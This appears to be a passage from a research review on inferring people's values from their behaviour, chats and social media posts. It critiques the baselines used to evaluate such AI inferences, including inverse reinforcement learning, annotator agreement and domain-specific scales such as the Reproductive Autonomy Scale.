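Skimina and colleagues found a clear pattern of behaviour for only four of the 19 values: self-direction–thought, stimulation, tradition and universalism–nature. Nine values showed no noticeable pattern. This reflects the list of behaviours as much as the values, since the list contained hardly anything about work, cooperation or conflict. A robot that sees only someone's kitchen would have the same gaps in its evidence.

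Yang and colleagues used behaviours matched to each value and got much higher correlations. Their 532 respondents rated how often they had performed each of 85 behaviours in the past year. Eleven of the 19 values correlated more strongly with the behaviours matched to them than with any others. The correlation for interpersonal conformity was 0.80.

That number should be discounted somewhat because it comes from a statistical model that corrects for unreliable measurement. With ordinary scores and an adjustment for gender, the link was only 0.34. Participants also answered the questionnaires on values and behaviour at the same time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge, but didn't correct for, some people's tendency to give high or low ratings regardless of content. That tendency may explain some odd results. The value of acting freely (self-direction–action) correlated at 0.07 with its own behaviours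 and at 0.48 with following rules. Universalism–concern correlated at 0.25 with its own behaviours but at 0.67 with those for societal security. A baseline built from these behaviours would often assign people the wrong value.

Values can also correlate with people's current behaviour without predicting their later behaviour. Young and West surveyed 2,196 Scottish pupils at age 15 and 1,256 of them again at 18 or 19. At 15, each standard deviation increase in anti-authority values was associated with a 17% to 67% higher likelihood of regular smoking, drinking or drug use, depending on the substance. After the researchers adjusted for background and earlier substance use, only anti-authority values and work ethic predicted later use, and only marginally.

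This is weaker evidence against the influence of values than it seems. If a girl's dislike of authority led her to smoke at 15 and she still smokes at 19, adjusting for her earlier smoking removes most of the effect of that value. For a study of AI, the result mainly shows that past behaviour strongly predicts later behaviour, whether or not anyone's values are known.

### One action, several values

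In their app study, Skimina and colleagues asked people what they were doing and how important each of nine values was to them at the time. The researchers then grouped the activities for which a value was unusually important. The table shows how these strong links between values and activities were distributed for some common activities.

| Activity | Values most often linked to it |
| --- | --- |
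| Watching TV | Hedonism 49%, stimulation 16% |
| Physical activity | Achievement 20%, power–resources 18%, hedonism 15%, personal security 13% |
| Cooking | Benevolence–caring 27%, power–resources 18% |
| Working | Universalism–concern 36%, interpersonal conformity 21%, achievement 15% |
| Sleeping | Power–resources 49%, hedonism 18%, personal security 15% |

For 14 of the 17 most common activities, people linked two or more values to the same activity. As with the man who cycles to work, we can't tell from a log of someone's runs which value motivates the runner.

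Some behaviours express opposite values in different people. Skimina and colleagues call these behaviours value-ambivalent, a term from earlier work by Lönnqvist and colleagues. If half of a choir sings to help the group and the other half sings to stand out, singing may correlate with neither benevolence nor achievement. Singing still expresses a value in every singer, so a weak correlation doesn't show that a behaviour has nothing to do with values.

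Asking people for their motives brings back the problems of self-report. Participants' answers linked sleep to power over resources, though hardly anyone sleeps for that reason. The question in the app was how important it was to "gain some advantage for yourself", and participants apparently thought of the benefits of a good night's rest. The question for universalism–concern was about helping "someone you did not know", which many people could say they do in their jobs. The researchers recognised both problems, but an AI scored against these answers would have had to reproduce the same errors to score well.

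### Why conduct alone can't identify values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that even a complete record of someone's behaviour isn't enough to establish what they want. Behaviour depends on both a person's goals and how they turn those goals into actions, including their habits, biases and mistakes. Observers see only the combined result, and they can explain it with almost any goals if they assume a suitable way of acting on them.

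Take a man who passes a collection tin every day and never gives. Here are three explanations, where the numbers show how much he wants each outcome:

| Giving | Keeping the money | How he chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | He does what he wants most |
| 1 | 0 | He always does what he wants least |
| 0 | 0 | He keeps his money whatever he wants |

All three explanations predict that he will keep his money tomorrow and every day after, so watching him for longer won't show which one is right. The second and third are absurd, but milder versions are common. For example, he may want to give but always be looking at his phone when he passes.

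Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes a person's goals and way of choosing. A correct account of a person's goals and mistakes implies all of their behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The absurd explanations need only that description plus a short addition, such as "and he wants whatever he does", so they are never much more complex than the correct account and may well be simpler.

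People still infer each other's values from conduct every day, and they often get them right because they make assumptions about what human beings usually want and how they usually go wrong. If the man says "I keep forgetting" and looks embarrassed, we take this as a sign that he wanted to give. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such assumptions can't come from the behaviour alone. This applies to surveys as well, since ticking "like me" is also behaviour, and we have to assume that the person means it. A behavioural baseline needs more assumptions than a survey does, and a study that uses one should state them.

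### What learning algorithms assume

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer goals from actions. The methods represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and search for a function under which the observed actions would have been good choices. Many functions fit, so the methods add assumptions to narrow them down, usually starting with the assumption that the person chooses well.

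Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt this to values in their 2026 study of individual agents. They first score every option on each value, then look for the weights a person uses to combine the scores. In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city and a longer one on the motorway.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
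| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, yet takes the less efficient motorway because it saves so much fuel. An observer who assumed that the most important value decides every choice would wrongly conclude that she puts sustainability first. The weights also depend on the units in which each value is scored. If the researchers halved all the sustainability scores, they would have to double the weight on sustainability to explain the same choices. A weight of 2 therefore doesn't mean that efficiency matters twice as much in any absolute sense, and researchers can't compare it directly with a score on the PVQ-RR.

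The method makes three main assumptions. First, a journey's score on a value is the sum of the scores of its parts. Second, a person's overall judgement is a weighted sum of the values, with no negative weights. Third, people choose by their values, and other considerations only break ties. The third is hard to believe, because tiredness, lack of money and habit also affect which route people take. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their model largely leaves out individual needs and other motives.

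Many versions allow for mistakes, but assume that serious ones are rare. The maximum-entropy version that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use, for example, assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose better actions. Habits can break this assumption. If a woman drives to work every day out of habit, although she would prefer the train on reflection, the algorithm will infer that she values whatever the car offers.

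Even if mistakes are random, choices don't show how strongly someone holds a value. In a common model of paired choices, the odds of choosing A over B are

P(A)/P(B) = exp[β(U(A) − U(B))]

where U is how much the person values each option and β is how consistently they act on it. Someone who takes the train rather than the plane on 73% of trips has odds of about 2.7, so β times the difference in value is 1. The difference could be 1 with a β of 1, or 2 with a β of 0.5. She may care a little and choose consistently, or care a lot and choose erratically.

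### Tests on simulated and real choices

Because nobody knows a person's true weights, researchers often test these methods on simulated people whose weights they set themselves. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers on a simplified map of Shanghai's roads. The drivers gave different weights to sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and the algorithm had to recover those weights from their routes. The table shows three of the ten cases. The last column gives the share of random pairs of routes that the learned weights ranked as the driver would.

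| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Correct rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The learned weights reproduced the drivers' routes, apart from ties between equally good ones. But in the last case, the algorithm gave sustainability a weight of 0.15 for a driver who didn't care about it at all, and it rated comfort and efficiency as nearly equal when one mattered twice as much as the other. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so it's hard to tell from the routes whether a driver cares about speed or fuel.

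These conditions favoured the algorithm. The simulated drivers always chose the best route by their own weights, and the algorithm had access to their complete rules for choosing, not just a sample of journeys. In a second simulation, with firefighters who balanced professional practice against saving lives at any cost, the algorithm recovered the weights almost exactly. The method can evidently work when its assumptions hold and the values don't overlap, but these simulations don't show how well it works for people.

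*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used an existing Swiss dataset in which 388 train travellers each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The choices were stated preferences, so nobody had to pay for or take the train they picked. The researchers decided in advance that the values behind these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

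A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, or about 7.3 of the nine. Sorting the travellers into three groups raised this to 84.5%, or about 7.6. The algorithm formed the groups using the same choices, so this small gain measures how well the groups fit those choices, not how well they predict new ones.

The names of the values are also doubtful. The single set of weights favoured comfort almost exclusively. The researchers had defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where these conflicted, the algorithm determined which route counted as more comfortable. They suspect that it did so in a way that fit people's choices, in which case "comfort" partly means whatever people chose.

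Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did have an outside check in the travellers' stated trip purposes, which the algorithm hadn't used. In the group that cared most about time, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% overall, or about 20 people instead of the expected 8. In the group that cared most about cost, 16% were going shopping, compared with 8% overall, but the group had only 38 people, so the difference is about three shoppers.

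The same check leaves it unclear whether the weights measure values. Travellers in the low-cost group had somewhat lower incomes and less access to a car, and an employer may well have paid for the business trips. People might choose cheap or fast trains for these reasons even if they had the same broad goals in life. A weight on ticket prices is closer to a preference than to a value, and it is little help in placing the traveller on Schwartz's circle.

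In a third study, on simulated societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the algorithms half of each simulated person's comparisons between courses of action and tested them on the other half. In an environment where a car had to balance reaching its destination, safety and comfort, the 2025 method got 77% of the unseen comparisons right. A new version, which requested further comparisons while it learned, got 91%. But the simulated people had 14 different sets of weights, and the new version sorted them into only four to six groups. This is partly by design, since the method favours few groups, but it means the new version could predict most choices while treating people with different priorities as the same.

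### Keeping the evidence and the baseline apart

If an AI infers from a woman's travel records that she cares about nature, the same records can't confirm it. They would fit that inference even if she takes the train only because she is afraid of flying. Researchers have to evaluate the AI on behaviour it hasn't seen, for example by giving it the records from January to June and testing it on those from July to December.

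Overlap between the AI's input and the observed behaviour is easy to miss when the input is text. If someone tells a chatbot about volunteering on Sunday, the chat already contains the same information as the volunteer rota. Researchers should remove such passages or test the AI on a period that the chats don't cover.

Splitting by date makes the test independent but not necessarily hard. People repeat themselves, so an AI could predict someone's behaviour in July from their behaviour in June without knowing what they value. Studies should therefore include a simple rule that assumes people will keep doing what they did before, just as survey studies need an average-profile guesser. A harder test holds out a different kind of behaviour. If an AI infers from a man's travel that he cares about nature, it could be tested on predicting what he buys or how he heats his home.

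The links between behaviours and values can also be circular. If a language model is used to link donations to universalism–concern, and the same model then infers values from bank records, any mistake about donations will affect both the baseline and the inferences and look like agreement. People, or at least a different model, should set the links in advance. Choosing behaviours because they correlate with the PVQ-RR makes the baseline partly a copy of that survey, so it can't serve as independent evidence when conduct and survey disagree.

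With these precautions, a held-out test can show that an AI predicts what people do. That may be enough for a robot that only has to predict when its owner will want help, but not for an AI meant to explain why people act as they do, since the simulated drivers' routes were predictable even where the weights were wrong. To test whether the AI has identified the right value, researchers need situations in which the rival explanations lead to different actions. A driver who cares about fuel and one who cares about time will choose differently if the fast road uses more fuel. A man who doesn't ask his robot for help may value his independence or may never have learned the command. Teaching him the command and watching whether he uses it would help show which explanation is right.

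## People as judges of the values expressed in text

One man in the study by Koo and colleagues uploaded his chats from two group projects, one he led and one in which he was an ordinary member. The system rated him higher on power and lower on benevolence in the project he led. He thought this made sense, because leading meant directing others and taking responsibility.

A general survey can't show whether these two profiles are right. The PVQ gives him a single score for power, so at least one of the profiles would differ from it even if both described his messages accurately. Another participant said he valued achievement far more than he expressed in his chats, so an accurate reading of those chats would not match his survey answers. When an AI estimates what someone expresses in one relationship or one post, the baseline has to be a judgement of that same material by its writer or by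 outside readers.

### Writers and readers

A writer knows what she meant, which remarks were jokes and what happened before the conversation began. But she may read into the text values she would have liked to express, and she can't easily tell how she comes across. Outside readers have less stake in her self-image. Several of them can also judge the same text, which lets researchers measure how much they agree.

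Writers and readers suit different purposes as judges. If a man posts a photo of his new car because he is glad he can visit his mother again, his followers may see a display of wealth. His reading is the better baseline for an AI that infers his values, while theirs is better for an AI that predicts how the post will come across.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' and readers' judgments of emotions rather than values. In the study, 123 US social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each post expressed. Six outside readers and five language models then inferred which emotions the author had expressed. The table shows averages over the emotions.

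| Judge | Share of the judge's labels that the author had chosen | Share of the author's labels that the judge found | F1 (combines both) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readers of the same age group, gender and race | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| Readers who differed in at least two of these | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

The models did better because they found more of the emotions that authors had chosen, but they still missed half. If judging values is similar, outside readers are a poor substitute for the author, and scoring a model against their judgments would penalize it for understanding the author better than they did.

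### A profile for each relationship

Koo and colleagues used the writers as judges. Their 18 participants, with a median age of 19.5, each uploaded three to seven chat logs, for a total of 79. Each log covered one contact or group. The system split a log wherever two hours had passed without a message, and Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small language model, rated each resulting conversation on Schwartz's ten original values. The researchers ran the model on university-managed servers to avoid sending private chats to a commercial service.

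A rating of 5 means the person strongly demonstrates the value, and 1 means they reject it or act against it. The system leaves "no data" answers out of the profile.

The profile for a relationship is a weighted average of the remaining ratings. The model also scores how revealing each conversation is (I) and how strong its evidence on each value is (C), both from 0 to 100, and the weight of a rating is

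w = (0.2 + 0.8 × I/100) × C/100

Suppose a long argument with a friend has an I of 100 and a C of 80 for benevolence, which gives it a weight of 0.8, and some small talk has an I of 0 and a C of 20, which gives it a weight of 0.04. If the model rated benevolence 4 in the argument and 1 in the small talk, the profile would show about 3.9, whereas a plain average would be 2.5.

The "no data" option helps only if the model uses it properly. In tests on the researchers' own chats, 38% of Gemma's ratings were 1, compared with 3.4% for the much stronger GPT-5.2. In more than two-thirds of the cases where Gemma gave a 1, GPT-5.2 had found no data. Koo and colleagues then added a warning to the prompt that a lack of evidence doesn't show opposition. This cut the number of 1s from 767 to 359, but they still made up 20% of the ratings. The researchers found quite a few of these defensible, since putting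 off work, for example, can be weak evidence against conformity. But some of the low scores in the study probably reflect a lack of evidence rather than opposition to the value.

### Two tests of the profiles

The first test was whether a value profile could identify which relationship a conversation came from. For each participant, the researchers averaged the ratings from 70% of the conversations in each relationship. They then took conversations from the remaining 30% and assigned each to the relationship with the most similar average. These assignments were correct 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% expected by chance, and 16 of the 18 participants were above their own chance level.

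A random guess is more likely to be right for a participant with three relationships than for one with seven, and conversations from the same participant aren't independent. The overall percentages don't account for either, so Koo and colleagues used a mixed model. It starts from each participant's chance level, estimates how far the odds of a correct answer exceed it on average, and allows the system to do better for some participants than for others. The odds of a correct answer were twice those expected by chance (95% interval 1.62 to 2.48). For someone with four relationships, that means a 40% probability of a correct answer (odds of 2 to 3) instead of 25% (odds of 1 to 3).

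A system can pass this test without measuring values well, because any error that is consistent within a relationship would help to identify that relationship. One participant belonged to a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, and he attributed his high achievement score there to the topic. The model also read the other people's messages for context, which may have influenced its ratings.

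The second test compared the system's results with participants' own views. Before seeing its output, participants rated up to ten statements of the form "I show more achievement toward this person than toward that one", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They gave 174 answers in total. For each statement, the researchers calculated the difference between the system's average ratings for the two relationships, in standard deviations.

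A second mixed model tested whether people agreed more strongly with a statement when the system had found a larger gap in the statement's direction, accounting for some people agreeing more readily than others. Each additional standard deviation in the gap multiplied the odds of stronger agreement by 1.78 (interval 1.43 to 2.23). Excluding neutral answers, the participant and the system agreed on the direction 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

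One man said some of his profiles were completely opposite to his answers, but after reading the conversations and the model's reasons, he said he couldn't dispute its logic. If the researchers had asked him only at the end, instead of recording his answers first, he would have counted as a success for the system.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. Many people expect to show more conformity toward a boss than toward a friend, and both the participant and the model may rely on that expectation. A stranger who knew only that one chat was with a boss and the other with a friend might also get well over half the directions right. Comparing the model's score with the stranger's would show how much the model learns from the chats themselves.

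### The differences nobody asked about

The system chose the statements by comparing every pair of a participant's relationships on every value, which makes 60 comparisons for someone with four relationships. It kept the statistically significant differences and used the ten largest. If a woman feels much more benevolent toward her sister than toward a colleague but the system rated the two relationships alike, the study would not record the miss. The 71.2% is therefore how often the system was right about the largest differences it found, and we don't know how many of the differences that people perceive it would find.

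Koo and colleagues chose this design because they doubt that people can judge subtle differences in how they come across. Random selection would have produced many cases in which the system detects a tiny difference and the participant doesn't. In those cases, the difference may be real, or the system may have fitted noise.

This is a good reason not to count every disagreement about a small difference as an error, but a difference that the system estimates to be small may be obvious to the person. The researchers could have asked participants to name the biggest differences between their relationships before the system chose any statements, then checked how many of those the system found.

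The interviews support the decision to use participants instead of outside readers. One man rejected a low universalism score in his chats with his mother because the model had taken a joke literally. Another participant's chat contained threatening religious language that came from an inside joke about *The Exorcist*. A third said teasing showed closeness in one friendship, and he linked the rise in his benevolence score to growing formality. An outside reader could easily have made the same mistakes and confirmed the model's scores.

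Participants' judgments are a hard baseline for a model to match because they draw on information that isn't in the text. One man texted his peers but phoned his father about anything important. His view of how he treats his father draws on those calls, so a system given only his texts may describe the texts correctly and still reach a different conclusion from his.

### How far readers agree

Public posts raise fewer privacy problems, so researchers can show them to many readers. *Whose Values?* collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and had 1,079 people rate 30 posts each for all 19 values, from 0 (not expressed) to 6. This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post. The table shows how closely one person's ratings of a post matched those from other sources.

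| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on average ratings | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

All these figures are low, partly because of the measure. Most values get a 0 on most posts. If two people each give a 1 to a different value and 0 to everything else, 17 of their 19 ratings match, but their correlation is about −0.06. The average also leaves out pairs who agree perfectly that a post expresses no values. The researchers therefore use the figures only to compare the sources.

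Raters sometimes disagree because they notice different things. In a post warning of a severe solar storm, one rater saw concern for others in the decision to share the warning, while another thought of the northern lights and saw humility and a love of nature. Neither misread the post. Raters may also disagree because they were tired or careless during a task that took about an hour. Having people rate some posts twice would help to separate lasting differences between raters from noise.

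Agreement can be even lower. In *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five computer science students labelled the values in 50 comments from a Dutch survey on energy policy. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was 0.014, barely above chance. Raters agree more on simpler questions. *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) asked only whether a post expressed any value, and kappa was 0.44 among crowd-workers and 0.53 among experts.

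### What low agreement does to a majority vote

Researchers often combine several readers' labels into one by majority vote or averaging. Suppose 60% of people see humility in a post and 40% don't. A panel of five random readers would vote "no humility" about 32% of the time, so whether a model's answer counts as correct can depend on which panel labeled the post. A panel of 101 would vote "humility" about 98% of the time, but two in five readers would still disagree with that label.

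Averaging ratings also makes it easy for a model to look better than people. In *Whose Values?*, the mean absolute error against the average rating was 0.76 for the trained GPT-4o and 1.11 for individual raters. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar result for 4,503 posts from the same dataset, with a root mean squared error (which penalises large errors more) of 1.45 for a language model and 1.74 for individual people.

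We should expect a competent model to come closer to the average rating than an individual rater does. Suppose six people rate a post and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. One person's rating will typically differ from the average of the other five by about 1.6 points. A model that predicted the whole population's average rating would typically differ from the average of the six by only about 0.6 points. Individuals give their own view rather than predict the average, so any difference of opinion adds to their measured error.

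Always guessing 0 is a harder baseline to beat. The averages published in *Whose Values?* imply that the typical rating was about 0.8, so this guess would give an error of about 0.8, nearly as good as the trained model's 0.76. On personal security, where the average rating was about 0.2, it would have beaten the model's error of 0.40. When ratings are this low, a low error doesn't show that a model can recognise a value when it is present.

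### Predicting each reader's view

*Whose Values?* argues for predicting which values a particular reader will see in a post instead of looking for one correct label. If readers reasonably disagree, using a single label means treating some of them as mistaken. A social media feed meant to show people posts that reflect certain values also needs these individual predictions, because a user may see different values in a post than the average reader does.

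The researchers built a personalised model that combines the trained GPT-4o's ratings with a reader's answers to 25 calibration questions about how far a particular post reflects a particular value. They had 51 people rate the same 30 posts, then chose the questions that best captured how those people disagreed. The personalised model's correlation with individual readers was 0.334, compared with 0.294 for the trained GPT-4o alone.

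That gain may not come entirely from personalisation. The personalised model was trained on ratings of about 3,000 posts, compared with 600 for the trained GPT-4o, so it may have learned more about readers in general. Giving it someone else's calibration answers would show how much the reader's own answers contribute. The test also used new posts but the same people, so it's unclear how well 25 answers would work for a reader whose other ratings weren't in the training data.

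Dobrinoiu and colleagues tried to predict each student's value labels from how that student labelled sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics in comments. A small language model's average F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.35 when it was given all four kinds of label for the comment and for nine similar comments. The best result, 0.44, was for the student who knew most about value theory. People who label more systematically may be easier to predict, but five students are too few to tell.

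A personalised model can also learn to reproduce a reader's misunderstandings. In *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) accept that a text can have several plausible readings but argue that definitions from value theory can rule some out. Someone who labels every cheerful post as hedonism, for example, isn't using Schwartz's concept. Milkova and Rudnev brought a model's labels closer to those of experts by repeatedly analysing its errors and revising its prompt. Experts who apply definitions are the better baseline for whether a text expresses a value in Schwartz's sense. Individual readers are the better baseline for how the text comes across to them, but neither group can establish what its author values.

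### Labels made by models

Human labels are expensive, so researchers increasingly have models produce the reference labels too. Models are very consistent. When Milkova and Rudnev asked ChatGPT three times whether posts expressed any value, kappa between the runs was 0.95. Yet ChatGPT matched the experts' majority labels no better than the crowd-workers did, with an F1 of 0.65 for both. It often mistook advertising and stock inspirational phrases for expressions of value, and it did so consistently. Milkova and Rudnev call the experts' labels a benchmark with its own uncertainty.

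Agreement between different models is stronger evidence than agreement between repeated runs of one model. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), two models, one specialised in values, labelled the main value in 43,165 Russian texts. The models agreed on 14,516, about a third. From these, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each of the ten values, and two people independently labelled every text selected.

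At least one of the two people chose the models' label for 95.0% of the texts. Single judgements matched the label 78.1% of the time, and two independent judgements at that rate would also produce about 95%. Both people agreed on a different value for only 13 of the 1,000 texts, which is more reassuring. The labels therefore seem mostly sound for this selection.

Chetvergov and colleagues then tested 20 models on the texts. On average, the models named the right value 68.3% of the time and included it in their top three 89.2% of the time. They mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of cases but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9%. On the 611 texts where both people had confirmed the label, accuracy was 70.6% and the main confusions were the same. These results are good evidence about which values models confuse in clear cases.

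The study provides little evidence about harder cases, because the researchers left out the two-thirds of texts on which the labelling models disagreed. This excluded any text that only one of those models understood, which probably makes the tested models look better than they would on ordinary messages. The human check was also narrower than reading someone's chats. People had to choose one of the ten values even if they saw none, and nobody asked the writers what they had meant.

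### Judging inferred motives

When an AI tries to infer why someone acts as they do, that person is harder to replace as a judge. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes screenshots of someone's computer use over several days and describes what the person does. It then looks for behaviours that recur or conflict, infers motives from them for each day, and repeats the process across days. For example, an earlier system recorded that a man used a timer website when he worked, while the new one inferred that he often turned to productivity tools only after many tasks had piled up.

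Nine users gave 174 ratings of statements the two systems made about them, on a scale from −3 to 3. The new system's statements scored 1.17 for revealing something important about the user, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's. They scored 1.30 for accuracy, compared with 1.72 for the earlier system's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra depth didn't reduce accuracy, because the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). With nine users, though, the study could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

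The users also read each inference before they judged it, which may have swayed them. The VAPT study gave people less of a cue, since they had to choose between unlabelled charts. Some inferences, such as that someone pursues several commitments without a clear focus, would fit many people. Mixing in statements inferred about other users would show how much of the accuracy rating depends on knowing the person.

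In a separate study of 12 people, users rejected some of the system's inferences. The system inferred that one man's cooking with friends was in tension with his research and implied that this was bad for him. He agreed about the tension but not that it was harmful, though the statement briefly made him wonder whether he had a problem. Another user, whom the system had observed only during her spring break, said its statements described who she was at that moment but not how she sees herself in general.

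## Value frameworks made for one field

A woman with a high PVQ-RR score for self-direction wants to make her own decisions in life, but the score doesn't show how she wants to decide about an operation. She may want to choose the treatment alone, settle it with her family, or find a doctor she trusts and follow his advice. An AI helping her prepare for the appointment needs to know which she wants, and it couldn't tell from even a perfect estimate of her value profile.

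In their study of train travellers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat the name of a value as a label whose meaning in a particular field comes from ranking the options there by how well they serve the value. They assume that people in one society largely agree on this ranking. That is plausible for cost efficiency, since everyone can see which ticket is cheaper, but less so for self-direction in a hospital. One patient may feel that her daughter's help keeps her independent, while another may feel that it takes the decision away from her.

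*Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for value lists for particular sectors, because some concerns, such as discrimination in hiring, are especially prominent in one sector. It also recommends keeping the sectors fairly broad, since critics worry that a narrow focus leads designers to overlook wider effects on society.

### Scales, lists and codes

People use the term "domain framework" for things that differ a great deal as baselines.

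| Framework | Who makes it | What it provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validated scale | Researchers who test questions on people in the field | A score for each person |
| Stakeholder list | Researchers and the people a decision affects | The values that matter in the field, without scores |
| Professional code | A professional body | The values its members ought to hold |

Lists of stakeholders' values are common in software design. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 51 methods for building values into software, and 31 of them collect values from sources such as stakeholders. A design team can use such a list to decide what to build, but to learn how much a particular user cares about privacy, someone still has to ask her to rate or rank the values.

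A professional code is even less like a personal baseline. Suppose a code requires nurses to put patients' dignity first, and an AI infers from a nurse's messages that she cares more about getting through her shift. The code can't show that the AI is wrong about her, because she may fall short of it. The professional ethics inventories that Yun and colleagues suggest would work as a baseline only if they measure how strongly each professional holds the values.

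### The Reproductive Autonomy Scale

Yun and colleagues' healthcare example is the Reproductive Autonomy Scale, which researchers in the US published in 2014. The researchers defined reproductive autonomy as a woman's power to decide about and control contraception, pregnancy and childbearing. They recruited women at family planning and abortion facilities, according to *Women empowerment in reproductive health*, a review of such measures. *Arabic validation of the Reproductive Autonomy Scale among Egyptian women* (2026) reports that they started with 26 questions and kept 14 after a factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike.

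Four questions are about decision making. A woman states whether she, her partner or both have the most say about whether to use contraception, which method to use, when to have a baby, and what to do if she became pregnant unintentionally. Each answer scores 1 for the partner, 2 for both and 3 for herself.

The other ten items are statements that she rates from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five describe coercion: her partner has stopped her from using contraception, has interfered with it, has made her use it against her will, would stop her if she wanted to use it, or has pressured her to become pregnant. The last five are about communication, such as whether she finds it easy to talk to her partner about sex and could tell him if she didn't want it.

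Riches, Barrett and Hall (2023), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of the Reproductive Autonomy Scale*, tested the scale in the UK. They checked the wording in interviews with 16 women, who had no trouble with it, and then ran an online survey in which 826 of the 845 eligible women answered all 14 items. The last column of the table, calculated from their published counts, shows how many answers one could match by always giving the most common one.

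| Subscale | Items | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation after three months | Matched by the most common answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision making | 4 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 59% |
| Freedom from coercion | 5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 91% |
| Communication | 5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 66% |

Some of the inconsistency over three months may be real change, because a woman's autonomy can shift when her relationship does.

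To test validity, Riches and colleagues looked at the 761 women who weren't trying to get pregnant. Each additional point on the total score was associated with 2.9 times the odds of using contraception (95% interval 1.58 to 5.33). A point is almost four standard deviations, so a difference of one standard deviation corresponds to only about 1.3 times the odds.

### Control is not a value

The scale measures how much control a woman has, not how much she wants. A woman who wants to plan her family with her husband, and does, scores 2 out of 3 for each shared decision. A woman whose partner leaves everything to her scores 3, even if she wishes he would take an interest. If the scores were read as measures of what the two women value, they would be in the wrong order.

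This affects most respondents. Asked who decides when to have a baby, 63% of the women answered that they and their partner had an equal say. Riches and colleagues discuss the problem and point out that sharing decisions can relieve women of a burden. They think the problem does little harm to the scale's main use, which is to find the women with the least control. That is reasonable for a clinic but doesn't help a study of values. Researchers also disagree about which answer shows more autonomy. According to the review, a similar scale from Nepal treats joint decisions as high agency and a woman's sole decisions as medium.

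A researcher could bring the decision-making questions closer to measuring values by also asking who *should* have the most say. Comparing the two sets of answers would then show whether a woman has the autonomy she wants. But the existing validation wouldn't cover the new questions, so the researcher would have to validate them separately.

### What an AI would have to infer

To compare an AI with the scale as it stands, a researcher would give the AI a woman's messages and have it answer the 14 items as she would. Most answers depend on facts about her relationship. If she writes that "we" have decided to wait until she finishes her degree, that is some evidence of who decides the timing. Her messages are much less likely to reveal whether her partner has ever interfered with her contraception.

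Guessing the most common answers matches 73% of all answers on the scale and 91% of those about coercion, but it misses every woman whose partner has coerced her. An AI that assumes nothing is wrong when a woman doesn't mention coercion would score as well while being no more useful for finding these women. Studies should therefore report how many of the coerced women the AI identifies and how many others it flags by mistake.

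They would also need many participants. In the UK sample of 826 women, 23 agreed with the most widely endorsed statement about coercion, and the five statements drew 77 agreements in total, so between 23 and 77 women reported some coercion. A study with 20 participants, like that of Yun and colleagues, would include, on average, fewer than two such women. For decision making, the low alpha would limit even a perfect AI to a correlation of about 0.78 with women's scores.

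No published study appears to have scored an AI's inferences about individuals' values against a validated scale made for one field. The closest is *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026). A language model interviewed people, who then answered 25 questions about dilemmas and filled in personality inventories. Another model predicted these answers from the interview, and the researchers compared its predictions with two baselines that didn't use the interview. They conclude that interviews reveal people's traits but not how they decide. If that also holds for decisions about health or work, an AI will need evidence from the field itself, not just a general conversation.

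### Building a list from people's own reasons

If a field has no scale, researchers can work out which values matter in it from what people have written about it. In *What values should an agent align with?*, Liscio and colleagues (2022) tested one such method, Axies, on two collections of comments in which Dutch citizens gave reasons for their policy choices. One had 59,461 comments on lifting COVID-19 restrictions, and the other had 3,221 on a municipality's future energy supply.

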